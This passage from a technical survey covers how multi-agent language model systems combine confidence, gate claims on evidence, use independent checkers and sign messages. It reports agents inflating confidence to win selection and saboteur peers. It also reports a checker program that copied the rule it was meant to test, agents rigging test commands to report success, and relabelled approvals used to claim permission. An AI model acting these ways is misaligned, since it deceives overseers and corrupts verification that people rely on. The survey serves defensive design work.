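A system that reports one final answer also needs one final confidence. If two agents have confidences c₁ and c₂ and their errors are independent, log-odds pooling gives

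if they agree: c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

if they disagree: c₁(1 − c₂) / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]

The second formula is the chance that the first agent is right, given that exactly one of them is. With confidences of 80% and 70%, the formulas give a 90% chance that the agents are right if they agree, and a 63% chance that the more confident one is right if they disagree.

Debating agents are not independent, so these results are too high. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) correct them by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount between 0 and 1, which they fit on questions with known answers. They tested 30 pairings of models and tasks, each with two ways of estimating confidence and two versions of their method. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of the 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that discount,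 two agents that agree with 80% and 70% confidence have a combined confidence of 81%, barely more than the first agent's alone.

In their method, an agent also keeps its first answer unless the debate raised its confidence by more than a learned threshold. The table gives each result as a change in F1 from the better single agent. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses. The last two rows use stated confidence, and the middle row is Elahi and colleagues' own run of Lin and Hooi's method.

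| Method | Yes-or-no questions | Stance, VAST | Stance, EZStance | Hate speech | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate with shared, corrected confidence | −5.3 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −2.8 | +4.4 |
| Threshold and pooling | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

The two stance tests involve judging whether a text supports or opposes something, which is often ambiguous. Sharing corrected confidence hardly improved on ordinary debate here, so its gains on Lin and Hooi's own benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks or models. The threshold avoided most of the losses but lowered the MMLU score by about a point.

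### Peers that lie on purpose

A scoring rule makes honest reporting a peer's best strategy only if the peer has nothing else to gain by misreporting. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents compete for two places, which went to the agents that reported the highest confidence. When the stated payoff rewarded only selection, agents raised their confidence by 21.8 points on average. Adding a Brier score cut the increase to 7.0 points, but 51.6% of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating still did so.

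The cause is the square in the Brier score. If exaggerating by an amount d wins a place worth b, and the score has a weight of η, the lie pays whenever

b > ηd²

With a weight of 1, an exaggeration of 10 percentage points is penalized by only 0.01. An agent close enough to the cutoff can gain by lying, no matter how large the weight is.

One remedy is to deduct the value of the place from the winner's payment, so that only the score affects what the agent gains. In their full method, Zhou and colleagues also charge agents for pushing others out and reward results that turn out to be right. They tested both versions on agents with a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With a Brier score alone, 75.3% of the agents lied to get past the cutoff. Deducting the value of the place cut this to 2.1%, and the full method cut it to 0.8%.

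The system can audit a random tenth of the answers and count each result ten times, which leaves the average incentive the same as under a full audit. But the payments then have 15 to 30 times the variance, so an honest agent can do badly through bad luck.

These payments can't restrain a saboteur that wants the group to adopt a wrong answer. Its reward lies outside the system, and Zhou and colleagues exclude outside benefits and collusion from their guarantee. Training has a similar gap because it improves only the agents the developer controls, so an outside peer can still report any confidence level.

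How well the other remedies work depends on the lying peer's past behavior. The table shows how they would affect the wrong peer that claims 98% confidence, assuming the honest peers are calibrated at 70%.

| Treatment of the 98% claim | Weight of the claim | Honest peers needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 3.89 | 5 |
| Every weight multiplied by 0.65 | 2.53 | 5 |
| All confidence capped at 90% | 2.20 | 3 |
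| Correction curve, peer usually right 40% of the time at this level | −0.41 | 0 |
| Correction curve, peer right 95% of the time at this level until now | 2.94 | 4 |

Applying the same discount to every peer doesn't help, because it shrinks the honest peers' weights by the same proportion. A correction curve works against a peer that always exaggerates, but neither it nor a reputation works against one that saves its lie for an important question. A cap limits the damage from any single lie, but it also limits a real expert's influence, so three mistaken peers at 70% confidence could outvote a peer that is truly right 98% of the time.

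An honest peer running on a different model may offer some protection against a confidently wrong one. In groups with one confidently wrong copy of Llama and two honest copies, Nilayam and colleagues replaced one of the honest copies with an honest agent running on a different model. Among problems that all the honest agents had first answered correctly, the share on which at least one of them ended up wrong fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. This comparison somewhat overstates the new agent's benefit, because the second figure counts the new agent and one Llama agent, while the first counts two Llama agents. The same replacement also helped groups of GPT-4.1 agents, though less on math, where the share fell from 9.1% to 5.4%.

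The checks in TrustBench are less vulnerable to peers that lie about their confidence, because a peer's claim to be 98% sure of a source doesn't affect whether the source exists.

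## Asking for evidence before adopting a claim

A receiver can also ask for the evidence behind a peer's claim and check it, instead of weighing how sure the peer sounds. Under the rule "no adoption without evidence", a teammate that blames the timeout must include its evidence with the diagnosis, and the receiver checks that evidence before merging anything.

### How an evidence gate works

An *evidence gate* is a step in which an agent checks the evidence for a claim before using it. The agent adopts the claim if the evidence supports it and rejects it if the evidence contradicts it. If the check is inconclusive, the agent holds the claim as a hypothesis, which it may investigate but not rely on.

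An agent working quickly may treat "I found nothing wrong" as a pass. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a proposal for reusing evidence about agents' skills, guards against this by rating each piece of evidence 1, 0 or "?" and counting only the 1s as support. It also keeps relevant failed tests as possible objections, even when they don't qualify as support, so that an agent can't hide bad results by filtering them out.

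*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) grades each claim as refuted, unverified, partial or verified, and an intermediate claim can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. If a teammate proves that the timeout is zero but not that a zero timeout closes the connection, any step that needs both is unverified. The final outcome is exempt from this limit and gets its own check, because a flawed argument can still lead to a working patch.

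The evidence requirement should be stricter where an error would do more harm. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) block publication if a check finds a counterexample or reaches no result.

### Arguments, citations and artifacts

What a receiver can establish depends on the kind of grounds the peer sends.

| Grounds | In the bug example | What the receiver can establish | What stays open |
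|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | An explanation of how a zero timeout ends the session | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true |
| Citation | A link to the server's manual | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right and applies here |
| Checkable artifact | A test the receiver can run | Whether the result recurs | Whether the test measures the right thing |

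A proof that a computer can check is the strongest artifact, though someone must still confirm that the theorem matches the claim. A bare report that the tests passed doesn't count as an artifact.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses different checks for different kinds of claims. An agent submits each claim with a type of evidence and the location of the source, and a program fetches the source itself. The program compares exact claims, such as a savings goal of $20,000, directly with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the agent's wider argument can't affect the result. If the program can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and returns the reason to the agent.

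### Pramāṇa: a check for each type of claim

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard message format for claims that agents send each other. The title is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a means of valid knowledge. Each claim has one of four types, and the type determines how the claim is checked.

| Claim type | In the bug example | What verification does |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "The timeout is set to zero" | Fetches the record and compares the value |
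| Citation | "The manual says zero closes the connection" | Fetches the source and looks for the quoted excerpt |
| Inference | "So the timeout caused the exit" | Applies the named rule to the stated premises again |
| Analogy | "This matches last month's bug" | Recomputes the similarity to the earlier case |

Every check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Checking measurements and citations doesn't require a model's judgment, but the citation check confirms only that the manual contains the quoted words, not that they support the claim. The message also includes a hash of the source, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, so a receiver can detect later edits.

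For inferences and analogies, the result depends on the checking tool. A theorem prover or a rule engine gives the same answer every time. Where no such tool exists, a language model checks the claim, and its verdict may differ on a second run. Pramāṇa then provides only a record of the model's input and output. The diagnosis of the timeout is an inference, so the most important part of the message may get the least dependable check. If the sender of an analogy gives no similarity score, the check returns "verified" as long as the computation produces any score.

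Kadaboina has specified Pramāṇa and tested the software, but has not measured whether agents that use it accept fewer false claims. A program checked 38,563 possible states and found that none violated the system's rules, including the rule that no claim reaches a user without a verification entry in the log.

The only experiment tests the alternative, which is to have language models review code. Three Claude models voted on sound and deliberately broken versions of 100 programs. They caught 98% of the broken versions, but flagged 5% of the sound programs from one benchmark and 41.7% from another. Some of the supposedly sound programs in the second benchmark had real bugs that its tests missed, so some of those flags were correct.

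### Labeling a claim as unverified

In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) designs rules for exchanges between AI assistants that belong to different people. One, the *provenance envelope*, attaches four labels to a claim: its source, whether anyone has verified it, how well supported it is, and an instruction to treat it as a hypothesis to test. Another, *refute-by-default*, tells verifiers to try to disprove a claim rather than confirm it.

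Liu measured the envelope with Claude Opus 5 on 53 factual questions. The model had either full tools (web search, page retrieval and code execution) or search only. In most conditions, the prompt included another agent's answer.

| Other agent's answer | Wrong answer adopted, full tools | Wrong answer adopted, search only | Accuracy, search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Wrong | 4.2% | 54.2% | 34.0% |
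| Wrong, in an envelope | 1.4% | 49.5% | 33.5% |
| Wrong, shown after the model committed to its own | 1.4% | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Correct, no envelope | – | – | 99.5% |

The ability to check a claim made far more difference than the label. With search only, the envelope lowered adoption by about 5 points, and Liu's two planned analyses gave different results on whether the effect is distinguishable from chance. Having the model commit to an answer first worked better, but those prompts also differed in length and wording.

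The other agent's wrong answer did not lower accuracy in the search-only trials because it mostly replaced other wrong answers. When the model had committed to an answer first, it gave up only 2 of its 68 right answers for the other agent's wrong one, but it switched to that answer in 64 of the remaining 141 cases. But when the wrong answer arrived first, it raised the model's average stated confidence from 45.5 to 69.2 out of 100, so the next agent in a chain would receive an error stated more confidently.

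In the last row, a correct answer that the model could not fully check raised accuracy from 32.5% to 99.5%. An agent with a strict gate that refused every such claim would have lost that gain. Liu did not put correct answers in envelopes, so the envelope's effect on receptivity is unknown.

These adoption rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary work, because Liu chose questions that the model couldn't answer from memory and whose answers didn't appear on the first page of search results. Liu also calls the results exploratory, because the model exceeded its limit on tool calls too often.

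Nobody has measured the effect of refute-by-default in this framework. Liu's evidence is one incident, in which a verifier told to disprove some search results noticed that a code repository's popularity was growing suspiciously fast. A reviewer looking for confirmation had accepted the same data. Telling a verifier to refute claims could also make it reject more good ones, and a single success can't rule that out.

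### Responding to one peer's reasoning

Sometimes a peer can offer only an argument, as with a math problem. In ordinary debate, each agent sees every answer but doesn't have to examine any of them. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a step called TrueMAD, in which every agent writes separately to each of the others about the recipient's reasoning before each revision. The sender can point out an error, support a sound step, refine an incomplete one or ask a question. The recipient decides what to do with the advice.

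The experiment ran four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B for five rounds on competition math (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the agents' average final accuracy. The last two columns cover questions that at most one of the four agents answered correctly at first.

| Benchmark | Debate | TrueMAD | Debate, most wrong at first | TrueMAD, most wrong at first |
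|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 29.8% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 54.1% | 58.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 77.9% | 79.3% | 6.6% | 15.7% |

On average, TrueMAD raised the agents' accuracy by 3.6 points and the accuracy of their majority vote by 3.5 points. When at least three agents started with the right answer, final accuracy differed from that of ordinary debate by less than 2 points on every benchmark. TrueMAD helped agents correct mistakes without giving up many right answers, which suggests that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more cautious.

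Telling agents to evaluate their peers' answers, with no separate messages, raised accuracy by only about 0.6 points. However, four agents need 12 messages before each revision, which raises the total from 20 model calls per question to 68. When Bao and colleagues used the same number of extra calls for general notes about the discussion, accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with TrueMAD. It was 3.2 points lower when they used the calls for self-criticism. They did not compare TrueMAD with a simple vote among 68 independent answers.

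### Reaching a verdict with sources in hand

An agent that has sources can still misread them. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 718 claims from five expert-curated databases in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. One claim, which the experts reject, is that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC. Systems could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". The table combines the results across databases, weighted by their number of claims. All the systems, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

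| System | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Input tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no sources | 37% | 14% | 50% | 200 |
| Model with five retrieved abstracts | 47% | 34% | 19% | 2,000 |
| Claude Code with paper search | 68% | 15% | 17% | 280,000 |
| Codex with paper search | 68% | 18% | 15% | 280,000 |
| ProClaim, the researchers' own agent | 73% | 15% | 12% | 740,000 |

Giving the model five retrieved abstracts raised the share of right verdicts by 10 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 20. The model gave far more verdicts, but the abstracts often lacked the information it needed. On two of the biology databases, the model reached the right verdict 60.3% of the time with a single abstract chosen by experts, compared with 52.2% with five retrieved abstracts.

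A common error was to treat missing support as refutation. This came partly from the instructions, which defined "refute" to include claims that a thorough search fails to support, but reading a few abstracts is not a thorough search. In an evidence gate, an unsupported claim should remain a hypothesis until the agent has searched thoroughly.

ProClaim keeps a file of short facts, each linked to a paper and marked as supporting, refuting or neutral. Ai and colleagues tested Sonnet on a sample of 200 claims, giving it the same papers in different forms. It was right 77% of the time with the facts, 70% with the full texts where available and 65% with the abstracts. A peer may therefore help more by sending short, sourced facts than by sending whole documents. However, the model that extracted the facts was not set up to mislead, and a dishonest peer could leave out every fact that counts against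 its claim.

### When the evidence fails

Agents often cite real papers that don't fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 genuine citations that three models gave in answers to open biomedical questions. All of them would pass a gate that only checks whether a source exists, but just 37.4% fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported it in part and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second model that judged the same citations put the last figure at 10.6%.

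How often cited pages support the claims attached to them varies widely with the task and the judge. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Citations can also disappear during revision. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports that the research agent Sonar revised after reflecting on its own draft had no citations, so a well-cited first draft is weak evidence of a well-cited final one.

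Automatic checkers also make mistakes, especially on plausible mismatches. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker set to catch 90% of easy mismatches between claims and passages caught only 37% of the harder ones that people had identified. Tiltack and colleagues describe an outside study in which a checker in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers labeled as unsupported. A stricter method accepted only 41 of them, but it also accepted fewer of the supported answers.

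Requiring evidence before adopting a claim can make an agent more gullible if it accepts arguments as evidence. Hao and colleagues found that a plausible but wrong explanation persuades models more often than a wrong answer alone. In 487 cases from their five-agent debates, an agent kept its answer after rethinking it alone and after seeing its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Some of those changes were corrections, so ignoring explanations wouldn't solve the problem.

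*PRIME* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent report a conclusion only when it has recorded the required evidence. On 240 tasks where a language model judged some of that evidence, the gate wrongly approved 4.6% of conclusions. When the gate also required a second judgment that agreed with the first, this rate fell to 0.8%, but the score for useful, supported results fell from 57.5 to 55.1 and the agent needed 1.2 more model calls per task.

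Some true claims rest on evidence that only the sender can see. If the teammate watched the app crash on a machine that the receiver can't reach, Pramāṇa would mark the claim "unverifiable". Pramāṇa also doesn't prevent a peer from inventing a source on a website it controls. A cryptographic signature can show who produced a record, but not that its contents are true. For claims that no one can check, Liu would adjust their weight according to the sender's track record and send the high-stakes ones to a human. In the crash example, the receiver might first ask for a smaller test that reproduces the problem on its own machine.

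## Checking claims with independent agents

If a receiver can't check a claim itself, it can ask another agent to check it. For example, a second agent might review the teammate's patch. However, its approval adds little if it would have made the same mistake as the teammate or the first reviewer.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share e of wrong claims. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always miss the same claims. The chance that both miss a wrong claim is

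e² + r × e(1 − e)

The first term is the chance that two independent checkers both miss a wrong claim, and the second is the extra risk from shared blind spots. If each checker misses 20% of wrong claims, both miss 4% when they are independent and 12% when r is 0.5. The second checker therefore catches 80% of the wrong claims that the first missed when the two are independent, but only 40% when r is 0.5.

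Checkers also object to some sound claims. The table is based on the assumptions that each checker objects to 10% of sound claims, that these false alarms have the same correlation as the misses, and that an objection from either checker blocks a claim.

| Correlation (r) | Wrong claims that both miss | Sound claims blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
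| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An agent that rejects a claim whenever any checker objects will accept fewer false claims if its checkers are independent. It will also reject more sound claims, because independent checkers raise false alarms about different claims.

Longer chains of checkers have the same problem. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) considers a case where half of the original answers are right and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. If the checks are independent, only 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks will be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly ones that later checkers also tend to miss. If every checker misses the same tenth of the wrong answers, at least 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong, however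 many checks are added.

### How often models make the same mistake

Different language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies.

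Other researchers have measured r directly, using models that judge text or other models' answers. They convert it into *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the whole panel. For n judges, this is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studies models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares small open-weight models with leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers judges of product data.

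| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's test, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that unanimous independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. But Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

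A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. For 98.4% of the questions on the legal exam in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all errors made by either, 20.6% would still mean each model repeats about a third of the other's errors.

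Pairing a strong model with a weak one can reduce the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.44 among six leading models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. When the joint-miss formula is extended to checkers of unequal accuracy, these averages imply that two leading models both choose the wrong answer on about 5.5% of items, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%. However, the two leading models would disagree on about 11% of items and the mixed pair on about 35%, mostly because the small model is wrong so often. A developer using the mixed pair would have to settle about three times as many disagreements for a slight reduction in shared errors.

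### What can make a checker independent

Developers can separate a checker from the original agent in several ways, each of which leaves some shared errors in place.

| Kind of independence | In the bug example | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate context | A new session sees the patch but not the conversation behind it | The model's own blind spots |
| Different model | A model from another company reviews the patch | Misconceptions common to many models |
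| Separate evidence | The checker fetches the server log itself | A misreading of the log |
| Answering first | The checker writes its own diagnosis before it sees the teammate's | Errors from a shared model or source |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the first two in 900 review sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed this work under several conditions.

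A separate context made little difference on its own. When Claude reviewed the work in a new session, its F1 score was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the conversation that produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. When Claude reviewed the work a second time in that same conversation, its F1 score was only 21.7%.

Adding a review by a different model looked more useful than adding a second review by the same model. One fresh-context review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The counts for the mixed pair imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two reviewers' misses. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 64% of the errors.

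The comparison doesn't show that the difference between the models caused the gain, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where every session succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, but the difference was not significant. Using a different model is also not enough if that model is weak, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

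The figures of 56.7% and 42.7% also come from some of the best runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The scoring program may also have favored GPT-5.4. It looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, and nobody checked the matches by hand. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's data, the mixed pair led by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error.

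The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. Claude in a fresh context had the highest F1 on code (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4), but GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on the tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Outside reviewers sometimes objected because of gaps in their training data, most often by flagging a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A different model can therefore reject a correct claim just because its training data is older.

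A checker from the same model family as the agent it checks may be too lenient. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), models from four families compared answers. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, their average support was 0.55 for answers from their own family and 0.48 for answers from other families.

### When every agent reads the same source

A new session or a new model doesn't help much if every agent starts from the same false record. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FinVeriQA* with questions about company filings. They changed the key figure in a passage containing the answer by 18% to 27%, so that it was wrong but plausible. Mistral-7B then answered each of 60 questions five times.

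With the original passages, the five answers agreed 55% of the time and the majority answer was right 50% of the time. With the altered passages, agreement rose to 59% and accuracy fell to zero. A system that used agreement to measure confidence would therefore have been slightly more confident in the wrong answers.

The researchers then compared two ways of checking those wrong answers. One looked for the answer's figure in the passage the model had read, and the other looked in the original filing passage.

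| Model | Wrong answers caught with the shared passage | Caught with the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 60 questions | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, 40 questions | 68% | 90% |

The original passage revealed every error that the shared passage did, and many more. DeepSeek-R1-8B reasons step by step before it answers, but this did not help it recover the true figure, and its accuracy with the altered passages was 3%.

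The 77% and 90% are upper limits because the check always had a clean copy of the passage, which a working system may lack. When the passages were unaltered, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong figure half of the time, and neither check reduced the rate of undetected errors, probably because the model had copied the wrong figure from the passage and the checks found it there. To catch such errors, the checker also has to work out which figure answers the question.

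Agents in a large group can all rely on one source without this being obvious. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, therefore measure a group's strength by the smallest number of source faults that could corrupt enough votes to approve a decision. If a hundred reviewers all read the same server log, that number is one. Using different sources is safer, but they may still share a hidden cause. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that two apparently independent documents can both depend on a third that neither mentions.

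### When a checker copies

A checker can also rely on the conclusion it is supposed to test. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one agent turn the numerical entry requirements for a clinical trial, such as a minimum age, into a formal rule. A second agent wrote a program to apply the requirements, and a proof-checking tool tested whether the program always gave the same result as the rule.

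The program passed for 50 of 52 documents when both agents received the same list of requirements, already extracted from the text, but this setup gave them almost no chance to disagree. Maji then had each agent extract the requirements from the original text without seeing the other's version. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the program passed only 59.3% of the time. In 26.4% of cases the two extractions contradicted each other, and in the remaining 14.3% one agent missed something that the other found.

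These disagreements are useful warnings, but without an answer key they don't show which agent was right. One agent had instructions to read the text literally and the other to infer what it meant, which probably added to the disagreement. The agents disagreed more often on long documents. The two versions matched for 78.6% of documents with one to three requirements and 15.4% of those with eight or more.

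When the weaker GPT-4.1 nano wrote the program, only 13 (14.3%) passed, mostly because the model missed requirements. One of the 13 was a false success. The model had found no numerical limits in the text, so its program called the first agent's rule and returned the result. The tool approved the program because it was comparing the rule's output with itself. Maji found the shortcut by searching the code for calls to the rule, a check that would miss less obvious copying.

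A checker has less opportunity to copy if it answers before seeing other agents' conclusions. In an earlier pilot by Song, checkers that could see previous conclusions only confirmed them. In Liu's search-only trials, the model adopted fewer of a peer's wrong answers when it committed to its own answer first. For groups that vote, *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes hiding all votes until voting ends, but does not measure the effect.

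### Choosing a checker and its evidence

Changing the evidence had the largest measured effect in these studies, so a developer should first give the checker a source that the original agent didn't control. In the bug example, that could mean running the app again or fetching the server log directly. A program can do some of this without a model call. *Grading the Graders* (2026) accepts test results and measured values as independent grounds for a verdict but excludes another model's answer, because language models share causes of error.

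If the claim still needs judgment, the developer can send it to a different model of similar ability, in a new session. The checker should write its own answer from the sources before it sees the teammate's conclusion. It should also see evidence that the team has ignored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used Claude to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The exact rates are uncertain because they rely on Claude's reading of the records.

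In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a layered design with six agents and simulated patient records. Before an agent could save anything, fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. A separate model then compared the entry with all the source documents. Without these safeguards, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. The rate was 16.7% with the rules alone and 13.2% with both the rules and the model.

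Between 64% and 68% of the actions the safeguards blocked would have been harmless. Even so, the share of tasks agents completed correctly did not detectably fall, perhaps because each blocked agent received a reason and could revise its entry twice. Those revisions require extra calls, but they make a false alarm much less harmful than it would be if the rejection were final.

The cost of a second model check depends on how many claims pass the first, because the second checker reviews only those claims. Suppose a teammate makes 100 claims, 70 of them right, and the checkers have the error rates used at the start of this section.

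| Design | Model calls | Wrong claims adopted | Right claims blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 100 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Two checkers, r = 0.5 | 169 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Two independent checkers | 169 | 1.2 | 13.3 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 69 extra calls block 2.4 wrong claims and 3.2 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong claim would do. Further checkers usually add less. In Song's study, a third model raised the share of planted errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

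A developer can estimate r before paying for a second checker by giving both candidates the same 100 claims known to be wrong. If each misses 20, and 12 of those are claims that both miss, r is 0.5. Han recommends using errors the system's own agents have made, because a checker that easily spots artificial mistakes may still miss the ones those agents tend to make. The developer should repeat the test after a model update, because the update can change which errors the two checkers share.

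## Signed messages and records of origin

A checker can look for independent evidence only if it knows where a claim came from. In the bug example, five agents may tell the receiver that the timeout is to blame, but they may all have heard it from one teammate. Developers can add signatures and *provenance*, a record of a claim's source and the steps it passed through, so that the receiver can tell whether they did.

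### What a signature establishes

A *digital signature* is a number that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. Signatures prevent false claims of identity and give a reputation system a stable identity to attach its scores to.

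A message with a valid signature can still be false. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, gives the example of an agent that asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. The requesting agent says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. All three claims could be false. The agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a web page or mistaken a failed tool call for a success. If it signs the message with its own key, the signature will be valid either way.

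### What Agent2Agent signs

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely supported protocol for messages between agents from different developers. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Each A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its address, abilities and login method.

The specification lets the publisher sign this card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a program first puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, and then signs it. A client repeats the first step and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. This stops an attacker from copying a trusted card and changing only the address where clients send their work. According to *Card Signing*, from the agent framework AG2, signing a card and checking one are separate options in AG2 that a developer has to turn on.

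Google describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare is more cautious, saying that the signature shows the card is intact but the client must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key.

The protection also does not extend beyond the card. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed but Not Safe* that the specification defines no integrity fields for messages, their parts or the artifacts that agents produce. An encrypted connection protects a message between two services, but an agent that relays the message can still change it.

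### Evidence the agent cannot write

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), requires evidence from someone other than the agent making the claim. It works in four steps.

1. The agent's tool calls go through a *signer*, a separate service that the agent can't control. The signer holds all the keys, decides whether each call may go ahead and records it. For important calls, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
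2. The signer adds each record to a tamper-evident log. It computes a hash of every record, combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which it signs. Changing any old record would change that final hash. To prove that a record is in the log, the agent needs only the hashes along one path to the top, or about 20 for a log of a million records.
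3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the records behind each claim and asks the signer to sign everything together. The signer refuses if the agent names anyone but itself as the sender.
4. The receiver checks the signature, confirms that the records are in the log and tests whether they support the claim. It then marks each claim as proven, failed or unproven. If the only evidence is what the agent itself reported, the claim can't be marked as proven.

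The last test is the hardest because a genuine record can accompany a false claim. PCM therefore allows only claims that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a server, or that the agent wrote a file, and it has strict rules for each. For example, an agent can add a few characters to a test command so that it reports success whatever the tests find. PCM rejects a claim that tests passed if it rests on such a command, even if the log shows that the command ran and succeeded.

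Agents can misrepresent approvals in a similar way, because they name their own tool calls. An agent could ask Alice to approve reading a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and present her approval as permission for the refund. An early draft of PCM accepted approvals misused in this way. The current version requires linked records that show what Alice approved, and it can check that her approval covers the refund in the message.

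### What the proofs catch and miss

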